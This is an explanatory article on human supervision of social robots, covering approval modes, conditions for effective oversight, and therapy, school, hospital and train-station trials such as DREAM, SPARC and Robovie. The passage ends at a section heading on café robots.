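# Human-in-the-loop oversight for social robots: what it means, where it helps, and where it fails

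## Social robots and the ways a person can supervise them

A social robot's main work is interacting with people through speech, gesture or expression. People have tried these robots in hospitals, schools, shops and homes, and in many of these trials a person watches the robot, approves each action, or operates it directly. Human-in-the-loop oversight, in the strictest sense, means a person can decide on each action before the robot carries it out. Clinicians and engineers turned to it because they did not trust the robots to behave well alone with children or patients. Researchers disagree about how much it achieves. A supervisor may prevent real harm or may mostly reassure the people who bought the robot.

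NAO, a small humanoid robot, plays imitation and turn-taking games with autistic children in therapy sessions. An operator controlled POP Cart, a purpose-built shop robot, as it moved among customers. In one home study, a caregiver talked with elderly people through a robot much as they would in person. The last two examples come from Maure and Bruno's (2025) review, *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, which covers 70 studies published between January 2019 and July 2023.

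Until recently, these robots spoke almost entirely in lines that programmers had written beforehand. Maure and Bruno found no study in which a robot held a truly open-ended conversation by itself. The simplest robots recited a fixed script. Others chose between prepared lines based on what the user did, and one robot for autistic users registered only whether the user had answered, not what they said. Conversation was open-ended only when a human operator supplied the robot's words.

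Large language models, which compose new text in response to what a person says, removed that limit. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 86 studies of robots built on such models. They describe a move from rigid, task-specific software to robots that interpret context and generate their replies, though they call most of this research exploratory. A therapist can read a forty-line script before a session and remove the bad lines, but cannot review in advance a reply that the robot generates only after the child speaks.

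### Supervisor, robot and person served

A supervised social robot involves at least two people. The person served is the child, patient, customer or resident the robot interacts with. The supervisor is the person who can approve, block or replace the robot's actions. An operator is a supervisor who works remotely.

The engineer Thomas Sheridan sorted human-robot interaction into four types, which Wang and colleagues adopt: supervisory control, remote operation, automated vehicles and social interaction. A therapy robot falls under two of these types, because the child interacts with it socially while the therapist supervises it. The child and the therapist may understand the session very differently.

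Unlike a driver who fails to brake a partly automated car and is also in the crash, a therapist who lets a robot say something hurtful to a child is not hurt. The child bears the consequences, usually has no veto, and may not know that anyone is supervising. The association euRobotics, describing a European autism-therapy project called DREAM, noted that the more autonomous the robot is, the less control therapists have over its interaction with the child. In some applications, though, the person served operates the robot, and doing so is part of the help.

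### Before, during and after the session

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define human oversight as one or more people supervising a system, usually with the power to change how it runs or what results from it. They include adjusting the system's parameters, intervening while it runs and reversing its faulty decisions. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, likewise separate what people do before a robot runs from what they do while it runs. Timing is probably the most useful way to sort the options for a social robot, because it determines which mistakes a supervisor can still prevent.

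| When | What the supervisor does | What happens if the supervisor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Before: scripts, goals, limits | Decides what the robot may say and do | The robot runs on its makers' settings |
| During: active approval | Says yes to a proposed action | The robot waits, and so does the person served |
| During: passive approval | Says no within a short delay | The robot acts |
| During: takeover | Replaces the robot's own control with direct control | The robot carries on |
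| After: logs, alerts, review | Reads what happened and changes the next session | The same mistake can happen again |

In some settings, a person can supervise a robot largely by planning its work in advance. *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* gives the example of Mars rovers, whose operators write a program each day for a full day of independent work. A social robot's work is harder to plan because people's replies are hard to predict. A therapist can set a session's goal, games and forbidden topics beforehand, but situations will still come up that no one planned for.

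Active and passive approval look almost the same on a screen, but if the supervisor is distracted, the robot pauses awkwardly under active approval and takes an unchecked action under passive approval. Review after the session happens too late to change what the child has already heard. Software can still log everything and alert a person to suspicious passages, and that person can rewrite the script for the next day.

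### In the loop, on the loop, and the levels of autonomy

Both kinds of approval put the human in the loop, since the supervisor can decide on each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so a takeover often comes after something has started to go wrong. In full remote control, or teleoperation, the operator picks the robot's every word and movement.

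Wizard of Oz is a method in which a hidden person controls a robot that appears to act by itself. This concealment distinguishes it from ordinary remote control, in which the person interacting with the robot knows that someone is operating it. Researchers use the term loosely, and Maure and Bruno apply it to any amount of human control, with an operator who is often hidden. According to the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018), therapy research typically used this method, with patients unaware of the operator, but it was too demanding for therapists to sustain. The workshop's organisers wanted more autonomous robots that therapists would still supervise. DREAM's version was supervised autonomy, in which the robot chooses actions toward goals set by a supervisor, who can override each action before the robot carries it out.

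Engineers usually place such arrangements on a scale. The best-known scale, from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), has ten levels. In the version that later writers reprint most often, the person does everything at level one. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level seven it acts and then informs the person, and at level ten it acts and ignores the person. Remote control is therefore level one, active approval is level five and passive approval is level six. A human on the loop belongs around level seven, although the scale has no exact place for a person who interrupts an action halfway through.

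Beer, Fisk and Rogers drew up a ten-level autonomy scale specifically for robots. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) describes the scale, which defines autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its environment, plan and act toward a goal without external control. Each level assigns sensing, planning and acting to the human, the robot or both. At the batch processing level, for instance, both sense the surroundings, the human alone sets the goals and plans, and the robot carries out the plan. A therapist who writes a script for the robot to perform is working at roughly that level.

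Considering each job separately suits social robots, because people often take over one and leave the rest to the robot. In 12 of the 70 studies that Maure and Bruno examined, a human did the robot's listening, mainly because people still recognised speech far better than the software did. The robot always handled touch by itself. The reviewers classed 48 of the robots as fully autonomous, 12 as partly autonomous and 10 as not autonomous. Those numbers need some care, because the search terms favoured automated robots and the reviewers credited the robot with any job that either it or a human could do. The numbers also show very little about who could have stopped the robot, because they are based on who normally did the sensing and acting.

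A more basic complaint is that these scales treat robot autonomy and human control as a single quantity, so more of one must mean less of the other. Reinmund and colleagues collect several versions of this objection, including Ben Shneiderman's proposal to measure the two separately, so that a system can score high on both. Kim and colleagues also find a single scale too narrow, and their taxonomy has six forms of autonomy. The complaint seems right for social robots. A receptionist robot that plays prepared lines with nobody watching counts as fully autonomous. A robot that composes every sentence with a language model, subject to a therapist's veto, ranks lower, even though it is far more likely to say something unexpected.

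A robot's level of autonomy can also change during operation as the context changes. Reinmund and colleagues call this variable autonomy. Their example is a care robot that helps older adults with medication. For some people it only needs to give spoken reminders, while for someone with dementia it may have to move around the house and do much more by itself. Each change alters the supervisor's job, and the supervisor has to know that it has happened.

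### When a supervisor can be effective

A person who has a veto may not be able to use it well. Sterz and colleagues start from the view that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk. They argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Suppose a NAO robot is playing an imitation game with a six-year-old autistic boy. A door slams in the corridor, and he stops copying the robot and covers his ears. The software records a failed attempt and queues the sentence "No, that's not right, try again." The therapist's tablet shows the sentence and a cancel button.

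Causal power is the ability to change the outcome. The button has to stop the sentence before it reaches the loudspeaker, and the therapist needs a replacement, perhaps a pause or a calming phrase. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. A working control can come close to being a pseudo-option if the supervisor has only a split second to override, because they may not manage to press anything in time.

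Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and how to reduce it. The therapist has to see the robot's sentence before it is spoken, have heard the door, and know that this boy takes correction badly. The tablet provides only the first of these. A remote operator who can see the boy but can't hear the corridor might think he is refusing to play and let the robot say the sentence. The therapist doesn't need to understand why the software scored a failure, as long as it is clear that the sentence is wrong.

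The therapist also needs self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. By the sixth session of the day, after forty harmless sentences in a row, the therapist may be looking at the tablet without reading it. Sterz and colleagues describe a job overseeing self-driving vehicles that is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, and they conclude that such oversight would be ineffective. They do allow for reflexes, so a therapist who presses the cancel button without thinking still counts as being in control. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking, can weaken both self-control and epistemic access.

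The therapist must also have fitting intentions, which means wanting to protect the boy while giving other interests their due weight. If the therapist is also running a study that needs twenty completed attempts, cancelling the sentence spoils the data. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict. They also suggest that people who must file a report after every override may let bad outputs pass to avoid explaining themselves.

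They argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so an effective supervisor is a morally responsible one with the right intentions. If the cancel button did not work, the therapist was not morally responsible for stopping the sentence, regardless of any legal responsibility.

Sterz and colleagues based these conditions on argument rather than experiment, and deliberately left open how much power or knowledge is enough in a given setting. Whenever a supervisor misses something, one can say afterwards that access or attention was insufficient, so the definition does not predict which supervisors will fail. It is more useful as a checklist for designing the supervisor's job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) develops it in this way, with advice for the people who build supervisors' screens. According to that paper, designers may be unable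 to keep out people with bad intentions, but motivating and satisfying work should make good intentions more likely.

### Why conversation is hard to supervise

Sterz and colleagues' examples include a factory robot and a program that assesses university applications. Both are easier to supervise than the boy's robot. An admissions officer can overrule a recommendation before any applicant hears of it. The factory robot has a stop button, and an arm that has stopped moving is usually safe. But once the boy has heard that he got it wrong, nobody can take the sentence back, and he would have to make sense of an apology too. Stopping the robot can also affect him, because if it falls silent after he asks a question, it may seem to be ignoring him.

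People also expect a robot to answer at once, and the time a supervisor spends reading delays the answer. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* treats interaction that involves talk and emotional cues as a reason to give robots more autonomy, so that they can react to their surroundings independently. But the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* say that in certain therapeutic scenarios every action should suit the goals of the therapy, the context and the state of the patient, and that a robot's own choices will not be perfect. The need for quick answers therefore favors leaving the robot unsupervised in some of the situations where an unchecked action is least acceptable.

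What counts as a robot's error can depend on the person it is helping. In a paper in the same proceedings, Wilson and Tickle-Degnen imagine a robot helping someone sort pills into a grid. The person puts one in the wrong place. If the robot keeps quiet, the person has a chance to notice unaided. If it says "I think you made a mistake somewhere", a person who cannot find the mistake may feel lost and give up. Either response could be the error, depending on how much difficulty the person is having, so a supervisor who approves the hint for one patient learns little about whether it would help the next.

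A therapist supervising a robot may not be able to tell from the patient's face whether a sentence was appropriate. Shukla, Oliver and Puig, also in the proceedings, report from their work with professional caregivers that people with intellectual disabilities have limited ability to recognise and express their own emotional states, so the researchers turned to measures such as heart rate. The therapist has only her knowledge of the patient to judge by, with no standard like the drawing a factory supervisor can check a part against, and two good therapists could easily disagree about the same sentence.

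## The case for a supervisor who can veto every action

The researchers who developed supervised autonomy started with robots that people operated by hand. They wanted to relieve the operator of most of that work while still letting a therapist or teacher stop any action before it reached the child. They argue that this veto is needed because the people these robots serve are vulnerable, the therapist or teacher knows what suits them, and someone has to answer for what the robot does.

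### The burden of operating a robot by hand

Kaspar, a small humanoid robot with a simplified human face, dates from 2005. Its developers at the University of Hertfordshire soon began using it with autistic children, at first with an operator controlling everything it did. Wood, Zaraki and colleagues (2019) explain in *Developing Kaspar* that this worked because the operator could fit the session closely to each child, and the robot needed no complicated software. But it could not last, because the operator had to watch the child and work the robot at the same time. This became especially demanding when the team introduced games that teach children what another person can and cannot see.

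Wizard of Oz control is also labor-intensive. Esteban, Baxter and colleagues (2017), who were building the DREAM autism-therapy system, point out in *How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy for Children* that it takes an extra person to run the robot. Therapists also have more work after the session, because a remote-controlled robot keeps no record of how the child performed and they have to annotate the videos by hand.

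The Kaspar team had already tried doing without the operator. Children played a cooperative game with the second version of the robot that ran without human control, and pairs of children worked together better afterwards. But only some children could play it. Those with more severe autism needed someone to adjust the game as it went along, which the fixed set-up did not allow. The game also relied on motion controllers strapped to the players' arms, which some autistic children find uncomfortable. From then on the team concentrated on semi-autonomous robots. Supervision was therefore useful not only for preventing harm but also for making the robot usable with children whom a fixed program did not suit.

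### Why the veto covers every action

Wood and colleagues argue for keeping a person in control because sensing software makes mistakes, and a robot that responds wrongly may distress an autistic child or encourage the wrong behaviour. Esteban and colleagues go further and say that full autonomy is not even desirable with these children. They want every action to suit the child, so a supervisor who can only end the session or correct the robot afterwards is not enough.

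In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) base a further argument for supervision on how robots learn. Reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, works best where mistakes are quick and do little harm, so engineers usually run it in a simulator. No simulator reproduces a child's behaviour well enough, and a person who loses trust in a robot may never regain it. Senft and colleagues therefore ask for a robot that behaves acceptably from the first minute, learns from few sessions, and fits into the routine of a teacher with no technical training. A robot that starts with no knowledge can behave acceptably that early only if a competent person checks its actions.

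They think the supervisor should be the therapist or teacher, because engineers rarely know how the robot ought to behave. Engineers usually deal with this by interviewing the experts, writing a program, showing it to them and repeating the process. A therapist who corrects the robot during a session avoids most of that work, and can probably correct things she would struggle to put into a specification.

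Senft and colleagues also list accountability among the reasons for human control, though they do not develop the point. If a robot says something hurtful to a child and a therapist could have stopped it, the parents can ask the therapist about it instead of having to take the matter up with people who were not in the room.

In a survey by the DREAM researchers, about 85% of respondents found it ethically acceptable to use social robots in therapy for autistic children, but only 26% accepted robots that replace therapists in teaching skills. This suggests that many people want a therapist to stay involved. Parents of autistic children made up 22% of the sample and therapists or teachers 16%, so the survey is fairly weak evidence of what the people most directly involved think.

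### How the DREAM system works

The child sits at a table opposite a NAO robot and plays games to practise imitation, turn-taking and looking where someone else is looking. In the imitation game, the robot might raise its arms and tell the child to copy it. The system then goes through four stages before the robot's next action.

1. **Sensing.** Three cameras and two depth sensors record the child. Software estimates where the child is looking, follows the positions of the joints, tracks the toys on the table, and processes speech and facial expression.
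2. **Interpretation.** Other software compares these measurements with behaviours that therapists have defined, using sessions that therapists annotated as its examples. It gives a probability for each behaviour instead of settling on one. From the recent history it then estimates how engaged and motivated the child is and how well the game is going. It can also report that it has failed to classify anything.
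3. **Proposal.** The controller normally proposes the next step in the therapist's script. If the child has looked away, it can leave the script and propose something to win back the child's attention.
4. **Override.** The therapist's screen shows the script on one side and, on the other, a set of actions with which to overrule the robot. The robot then carries out either its own proposal or the therapist's choice.

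The therapist can also rule out behaviours beforehand if a child is sensitive to them. When the robot detects that it cannot act, because of a technical limit or an ethical issue, it switches to neutral behaviour and asks the therapist for help. Esteban and colleagues did not want it to freeze, since that might look unnatural to the child.

The override comes last because an error at any earlier stage carries through to the proposal. Esteban and colleagues list many possible errors. The software recognised happiness better than other expressions, lost track of joints when one part of the body covered another, and could follow toys only against a plain background such as a white table. A therapist in the room has none of these problems. If she can see that a proposal is bad, she can reject it without working out which stage went wrong.

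Esteban and colleagues left open whether the child should know about an override. The therapist could overrule the robot openly, so that the child learns that robots make mistakes as people do, or could use a code word that the child would not recognise.

Their paper describes the design but does not report a trial of it. Their clinical results at that point were mixed and came from a first phase in which a hidden operator imitated the planned system.

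### SPARC: learning from the supervisor's choices

The system described so far proposes actions but does not get better at proposing them. The DREAM researchers developed SPARC (supervised progressively autonomous robot competencies) so that the proposals would improve over time. Senft and colleagues compare it to predictive text on a phone, which suggests better words the more a person types.

Researchers tested this approach in two English primary schools. Each child, aged eight to ten, played a touchscreen game about which animals eat what, and had to keep ten animals alive by feeding them. A NAO robot sat across the screen from the child. A psychology PhD student, whom the researchers call the teacher, supervised the robot from a tablet. The robot had 655 possible actions, such as moving an animal towards its food, reminding the child of the rules, or offering encouragement or congratulations.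 The software described each moment of the game with 210 numbers between 0 and 1, including each animal's energy, the distances between items and the time since the child last touched something.

The procedure runs as follows.

1. At first the robot offers no help by itself. The teacher picks an action, *a*, and marks on the tablet which features of the game are relevant to it.
2. The software stores an example with three parts: the action *a*, the marked features *s′*, and a reward *r*, which is 1 for an action the teacher chose.
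3. Twice a second, the software compares the current state of the game with its stored examples, looking only at the features marked in each. For every action it finds the closest example and uses it to estimate the reward that the action would earn now.
4. If the best action scores well enough, it appears on the tablet as a proposal.
5. The teacher can confirm the proposal (*r* = 1), cancel it (*r* = −1) or choose a different action. If she does nothing, the robot carries out the proposal after a short delay.
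6. The software adds her decision to its examples and carries on.

The robot can learn from so few sessions because the teacher marks the relevant features. Two moments in a game hardly ever match on all 210 numbers. But if the teacher moves the mouse towards the wheat and marks only the mouse's energy and its distance from the wheat, the example applies whatever the eagle is doing.

### One minute of supervision

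Senft and colleagues published a log of the first minute of play with the 23rd of the 25 children the teacher supervised. The log contains eight proposals.

| Proposal | What had just happened | What the robot proposed | What the teacher did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 s | The frog ate a fly | Congratulate | Chose "wait" at 7.6 s |
| 14.6 s | The fly ate an apple | Encourage | Confirmed at 16.9 s |
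| 20.6 s | The snake ate a bird, then failed to eat wheat | Congratulate | At 23.4 s, moved the dragonfly towards the fly instead |
| 30.7 s | The dragonfly failed to eat an apple | Encourage | Chose "wait" at 31.8 s |
| 34.7 s | The child picked up the wolf | Remind of the rules | Chose "wait" at 36.0 s |
| 38.3 s | The child picked up the grasshopper | Congratulate | At 44.4 s, moved the mouse towards the wheat instead |
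| 51.4 s | The mouse ate wheat | Congratulate | Confirmed at 52.3 s |
| 54.4 s | The mouse ate wheat again | Congratulate | Chose "wait" at 56.1 s |

With the first "wait", the teacher objected only to the timing of the praise. The child had already picked up the next animal and fed it, and at 9.1 seconds the teacher chose a congratulation herself. The robot had chosen the right action about two and a half seconds too early. To learn from this, the software has to find a difference between a moment when praise was wrong and one a second and a half later when it was right. This is possible in principle because some of the 210 numbers change as time passes.

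A delay can also turn a reasonable proposal into a bad one. When the robot proposed a congratulation at 20.6 seconds, the snake had recently eaten a bird. Over the next three seconds, the child fed the bird to the eagle as well, and the bird died. The teacher replaced the congratulation a tenth of a second later. If she had let it go ahead, the robot would have praised the child just after an animal in the child's care had died.

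A teacher can also replace a proposed action instead of only refusing it. At 44.4 seconds, the robot proposed congratulating the child, but the teacher had it slide the mouse towards the wheat instead. The child tried a butterfly first, then fed the mouse the wheat. At 51.4 seconds, the robot again proposed a congratulation, and the teacher confirmed it in under a second.

The teacher answered all eight proposals and accepted only two, near the end of the robot's training. One minute with one child is weak evidence, but in this game she used the veto to correct the robot's choice of phrase and its timing. The researchers had written all the phrases in advance, and none was offensive or false. A therapist supervising a robot that composes its own sentences would also have to judge the wording.

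### What passive approval gives up

Senft and colleagues write that the teacher vets each action before the robot carries it out. Under passive approval, this is true only while she is paying attention. If she falls asleep, the robot carries out every proposal after the short delay. In the last part of their experiment, they created an autonomous robot for comparison in the same way, by replacing the teacher's tablet with software that accepted every proposal after that delay.

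They do not give the length of that delay. In the log, one proposal waited 6.1 seconds before the teacher replaced it, so either the delay was longer than that or the countdown stopped while she chose an alternative. The length matters a good deal because a long delay gives her time to think but means the robot praises the child for something they did several moves ago.

In the version of SPARC that Esteban and colleagues describe, the robot's software learns from the outcome whether or not the supervisor steps in. If a distracted therapist misses a bad proposal, the software can therefore count it as a good example, which makes the robot more likely to propose it again.

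The more recent software for Kaspar uses active approval. On the operator's screen, a red box shows the behaviour the software has inferred from its sensors, and a green box shows the behaviour it selects as correct for the current stage of the game. Kaspar does nothing until the operator permits the red one or substitutes the green one. Wood and colleagues tested this at a school with four autistic children, over 11 interactions. Lighting and other difficulties caused errors in the toy-recognition software, which a researcher had to override. The test was tiny, but these were real errors of the kind a veto is meant to catch. With passive approval, each would have gone through unless the researcher noticed it in time.

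Active approval requires the operator to press a button for every action, but passive approval may save less effort than it appears to. SPARC's teacher could have let good proposals go ahead without doing anything, yet in the minute of interaction that was published, she pressed a button for every one of them. She wrote in her diary that the robot was "a bit overwhelming". During the third session she was cancelling everything to be safe, including suggestions she might have liked. Senft and colleagues conclude that the robot proposed actions too often and sometimes left her no time to judge them properly.

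For a frightened or easily upset child, active approval seems the better default whenever the robot is about to correct, refuse or say something new. The robot could reasonably go ahead with praise that the therapist has heard many times, unless she objects. None of these researchers tested this combination or compared the two kinds of approval directly.

### Approving by risk

Some newer therapy robots ask for a decision only when something might be wrong. The alarm in the DREAM design already pointed this way.

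*Preclinical evaluation of a safety-aware multimodal robotic pipeline for human–robot interaction* (Guerra, Soldi and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm and a screen, to help people recovering from a stroke. It is meant first for patients with hemispatial inattention, who tend not to notice things on one side of them. The robot explains exercises, asks questions and reminds the patient to look towards it. The therapist picks the exercises and starts the session. The robot then runs the low-risk parts alone, speaking only sentences from a prepared set, and begins each exercise only once the patient has agreed. The patient can therefore veto an exercise too, unlike the children who played with SPARC's robot.

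The software sorts what the patient says into fixed categories. The robot answers questions such as "What should I do?" and continues the session. If the patient refuses once, it offers reassurance and asks again. It defers to the therapist after two refusals in a row, three consecutive replies that the software cannot interpret, or any request for help, report of feeling unwell or command to stop. It then waits for the therapist to decide whether to continue, repeat the exercise, skip it or end the session. The therapist also has an emergency stop.

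This is far less work for the therapist than making eight decisions a minute, but software now determines when she hears about a problem. Under SPARC, the teacher could see a bad proposal even when the robot had no data indicating a problem. Here, if a patient says quietly that he feels sick, whether the therapist finds out depends on the robot's speech recognition, which Guerra and colleagues found fragile. When participants answered open questions, 14% of the transcripts in the first session and 17% in the second looked suspicious, for instance because they were fragmentary or did not fit the question. The designers anticipated this and had the software treat unclear speech as unknown instead of guessing, but it takes three unknown replies in a row to bring in the therapist.

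Sixteen healthy adults tried the system twice, a month apart, and all of them completed both sessions. No session had to be interrupted, and the researchers did not deliberately provoke failures or measure how fast the emergency stop worked. The trial therefore shows that the robot can get through a normal session, but it provides almost no evidence about the escalation to the therapist, which is the part that is supposed to make the design safe. No stroke patient has used the system in a published test, and speech recognition may well be worse with patients because stroke can impair speech.

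Mobirobot, a NAO robot that leads exercises for children in hospital, gives the therapist simpler controls. *Interprofessional and Agile Development of Mobirobot* (Dyck, Galetzka and colleagues, 2026) describes its development with physiotherapists, doctors and a sports therapist. It is designed for children recovering from surgery or fractures, and for young psychiatric patients with depression or anxiety. The therapist puts together the exercise programme beforehand and can start, pause, resume or stop it from a tablet, but does not approve each action. Because the robot could not perceive how well a child was doing, the team chose motivational phrases that do not judge the child's performance, which prevents the kind of mistake SPARC's teacher repeatedly had to catch.

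Dyck and colleagues call manual intervention crucial because the robot cannot yet adapt fully to each patient. In physiotherapy, a therapist is always in the room. In psychiatry, therapists watch through a window in the door, because some patients with social anxiety liked being alone with the robot and did not want a camera recording them. From there, a therapist can see that a child has stopped exercising but may not hear what the robot has just said.

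That could matter because Mobirobot can also chat. Before and after training, a small language model running on a laptop composes its replies, and Dyck and colleagues describe no step at which a therapist approves them. The therapist can inspect the exercises in advance, and they come with a pause button, but there appears to be no check on individual sentences in the chat, which is the robot's least predictable behavior.

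The team has piloted Mobirobot with psychiatric patients and used it in hospital wards and an outpatient practice. A feasibility study was still under way when they wrote, so there are no results yet on whether patients benefit, how often therapists step in, or whether they step in soon enough.

### Whether supervision can taper off

In *Introducing CARESSER*, Andriella, Torras and colleagues (2022) accept the three demands that Senft and colleagues place on a learning robot. They add a fourth, that it must reduce the therapist's workload, because a robot that needs a therapist's full attention saves the therapist no time. They say that SPARC had not been shown to reduce this workload and that it needed an expert throughout the learning.

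SPARC's developers reply that supervision is heavy only at the start. As the robot's proposals improve, the supervisor should have less to correct, and the quality of the session should stay high throughout because she can still step in. Esteban and colleagues cite an early study in which a learning robot reduced the supervisor's workload. But the tests of SPARC before 2019 used either a simulation or a second robot in place of the person.

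The reduction did not appear with real children. Over 25 sessions, the numbers of proposals the teacher accepted, proposals she refused, and actions she started herself stayed roughly constant. She said the work became easier, and by the later sessions she could type notes on a laptop at the start of an interaction while monitoring the tablet. But she still tended to block proposals she considered valid. Senft and colleagues attribute this mainly to the robot's constant suggestions, and caution that another teacher might behave differently. Both points are fair, and it also seems possible that a conscientious supervisor with a veto will keep using it.

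A later study offers the developers better support. *LEADOR* (2021) describes how a fitness instructor taught a robot coach during a running programme. The robot he taught behaved better by itself than one following rules drawn up with expert advice. The instructor also saved time in a way nobody had planned, by having the next participant start warming up with the robot while he finished stretching with the previous one. Andriella and colleagues, discussing what appears to be the same trial, add that the robot learned suitable behaviour but did not learn when to offer help. Timing was also the most common thing SPARC's teacher had to correct.

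Andriella and colleagues have the therapist contribute before the sessions instead of supervising them. The therapist first describes each patient's abilities and works through the exercises with the patient. The software uses this information to build a simulated patient and trains on it, and the robot then runs the sessions alone. They tried the system with 22 older adults who had mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment. The robot draws on the therapist's knowledge, but the therapist can no longer veto its actions. These patients are arguably as vulnerable as the children for whom Esteban and colleagues thought a veto essential.

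Defenders of the veto can answer that tapering need not go that far, because a therapist might keep the power to stop any action but need it less often. But tapering saves the supervisor time only if some actions go unchecked. The fitness instructor could not have checked everything the robot said to one runner while he was stretching with another.

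## The case for a remote operator who steps in when needed

Some researchers would let a social robot run on its own, without a person checking everything it says, and call an operator when it can't handle a situation. Japanese groups led by Hiroshi Ishiguro, Takayuki Kanda and Tatsuya Kawahara have built social robots this way for well over a decade, and makers of home humanoids now offer remote operators as a service.

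Kawahara, Muramatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-autonomous avatar enabling unconstrained parallel conversations*, argue that a robot backed by a human operator need only handle the ordinary parts of a conversation and detect when it needs help. They add that skilled counsellors, interviewers and consultants are scarce and can each talk to only one person at a time. If software handled 80% of the service, they calculate, one person could serve five customers at once. Remote work would also let people who are disabled, or who look after children or elderly relatives, serve customers from home.

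The estimate that one operator can serve five customers assumes that no two of them need help at the same moment. If each of five conversations needed the operator a fifth of the time, at random, two or more would need her at once about a quarter of the time. The argument also depends on the robot detecting when it needs help, which engineers have found difficult to achieve.

### A robot at a train station

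*Field Trial of a Networked Robot at a Train Station* describes a six-day test of the idea. Shiomi, Sakamoto, Kanda, Ishiguro and colleagues first reported the test in 2008. They put Robovie, a wheeled humanoid 120 cm tall, near the foot of a staircase in a commuter station. It greeted people, played with children and gave directions to 38 nearby places. Floor sensors located the visitors so the robot could approach them and point the right way.

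Its weak point was speech recognition. The software had a vocabulary of about 100 words and had scored above 90% in the laboratory, but in the station it correctly recognised only 21% of the 1,571 utterances it picked up.

During some periods the robot ran entirely alone. During others it could call an operator, who by design did not monitor conversations until it called. This is less supervision than a human on the loop provides. The software called the operator when any of these things happened:

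- A motor overloaded, or a touch sensor reacted continuously for more than five seconds.
- The visitor said something like "That's not right" or "I don't understand".
- The robot offered directions twice and detected no answer.
- The robot went through more than ten behaviours without getting to directions.
- The robot offered directions three or more times in a row.

The last three rules are there because visitors who get a wrong answer rarely complain. Most of them just leave.

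When the robot called the operator, a sphere on the operator's screen turned red. The operator listened through the robot's microphone, watched through six ceiling cameras and chose from the robot's ready-made behaviours. If a visitor said "I'd like to go to the bus stop", the operator selected the bus-stop directions, and the robot spoke and pointed. The operator could also control individual joints or enter new sentences, but rarely did because it took too long. Most of the job was understanding speech that the software could not. When the visitor finished, the robot went back to running without the operator.

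The robot gave correct directions to 30% of 77 visitors when it worked alone and to 68% of 91 when it had an operator on call. Visitors also rated the robot with an operator higher for how well it understood them, how clearly it explained things and how natural it seemed. This is good evidence for having an operator step in when needed, because the operator did nothing until the robot called.

The robot often called the operator late. Shiomi and colleagues counted a visitor as needing the operator if the visitor looked at the robot in silence for ten seconds after it spoke, or asked for directions twice. Of the 85 times this happened, the robot called within ten seconds in 32, within twenty seconds in 61, and before the end of the conversation in 72. It called unnecessarily in only 23 of 490 other situations. Most of the remaining failures involved visitors who gave up before the operator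 took over.

Some failures never reached the operator. When the speech software mistook a visitor's words for the name of another place, the robot gave directions to that place without detecting a problem. Visitors who followed those directions would not be among the 85 cases, because they neither stood in silence nor asked twice. The robot therefore probably caught a smaller share of its mistakes than 72 out of 85.

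The operator controlled the robot for 25% of the trial, but nobody was talking to the robot for more than half of the trial. While visitors were there, the operator was in control 57% of the time. At that rate one person could not keep up with two busy robots, but Shiomi and colleagues hoped a few operators might eventually run hundreds. The 57% figure somewhat overstates the need for an operator, because the operator kept control until the visitor had finished, even if the difficult part was over.

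Conversation software has also improved a lot since then. Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* that large language models have largely solved coherent conversation in text, but that noise and several people talking at once are still problems. A robot like Robovie would probably need to call an operator much less often today. But a language model can give a fluent answer to a misheard question, and the station robot could not detect that kind of failure.

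### Detecting a conversation that is going badly

Kawahara and colleagues chose the task of attentive listening, in which an older person talks and the listener encourages them to go on. Unlike a request for directions, this task has no right answer. ERICA, an android from Kawahara's group, could do it alone for five to seven minutes, though less well than a person. It could not answer some simple questions, and some people stopped talking when they ran out of things to say.

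In the team's prototype, each user talks to a separate copy of the listening software on a laptop. A monitoring program follows all the conversations and decides once a minute whether to move the operator. It checks for three signs of trouble, in this order:

1. **Silence.** The user has not spoken for ten seconds.
2. **Inappropriate replies.** A language model judges each of the software's replies. If it finds more than half of those in the past minute inappropriate, the program calls the operator.
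3. **Disengagement.** Another model estimates whether the user is still interested, partly from how much substance there is in what they say and how often the software has fallen back on replies like "I see".

The operator then talks directly with the user for a while, perhaps suggesting a new topic, before the software takes over again.

This goes further than the station robot's list of rules because the program is designed to detect a bad reply even when the user does not object. It was not very accurate, however. The second model classified 68.4% of replies correctly, and the third classified 70.0% of one-minute segments correctly. Judging a minute at a time may cancel out some of the errors in single replies, but someone who falls silent just after a decision could wait most of a minute for help.

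Eighteen university students tried the prototype, half with software alone and half in groups of three sharing one operator. The students with an operator gave higher scores for understanding, smoothness and satisfaction. These results are encouraging but very preliminary. The team developed attentive listening for older people, not students, and talking to a person for part of the session might have raised the scores even if the program chose poor moments for the operator to step in.

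At the 2025 World Expo in Osaka, researchers from Kawahara's group and Osaka University tried having the operator call on a robot for help, instead of the robot calling on the operator. Lala and colleagues describe an operator who talked with a visitor through one small robot while a second robot stood by. The operator could press a button to have the second robot ask the visitor for more detail, suggest something different or back the operator up. A language model then wrote the sentence. The operator chose the kind of help but, by their account, did not approve the words. Although a person took part in the whole conversation, the second robot's sentences received less checking than those of the primary-school robot in the SPARC trial.

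### Working through robots in a café

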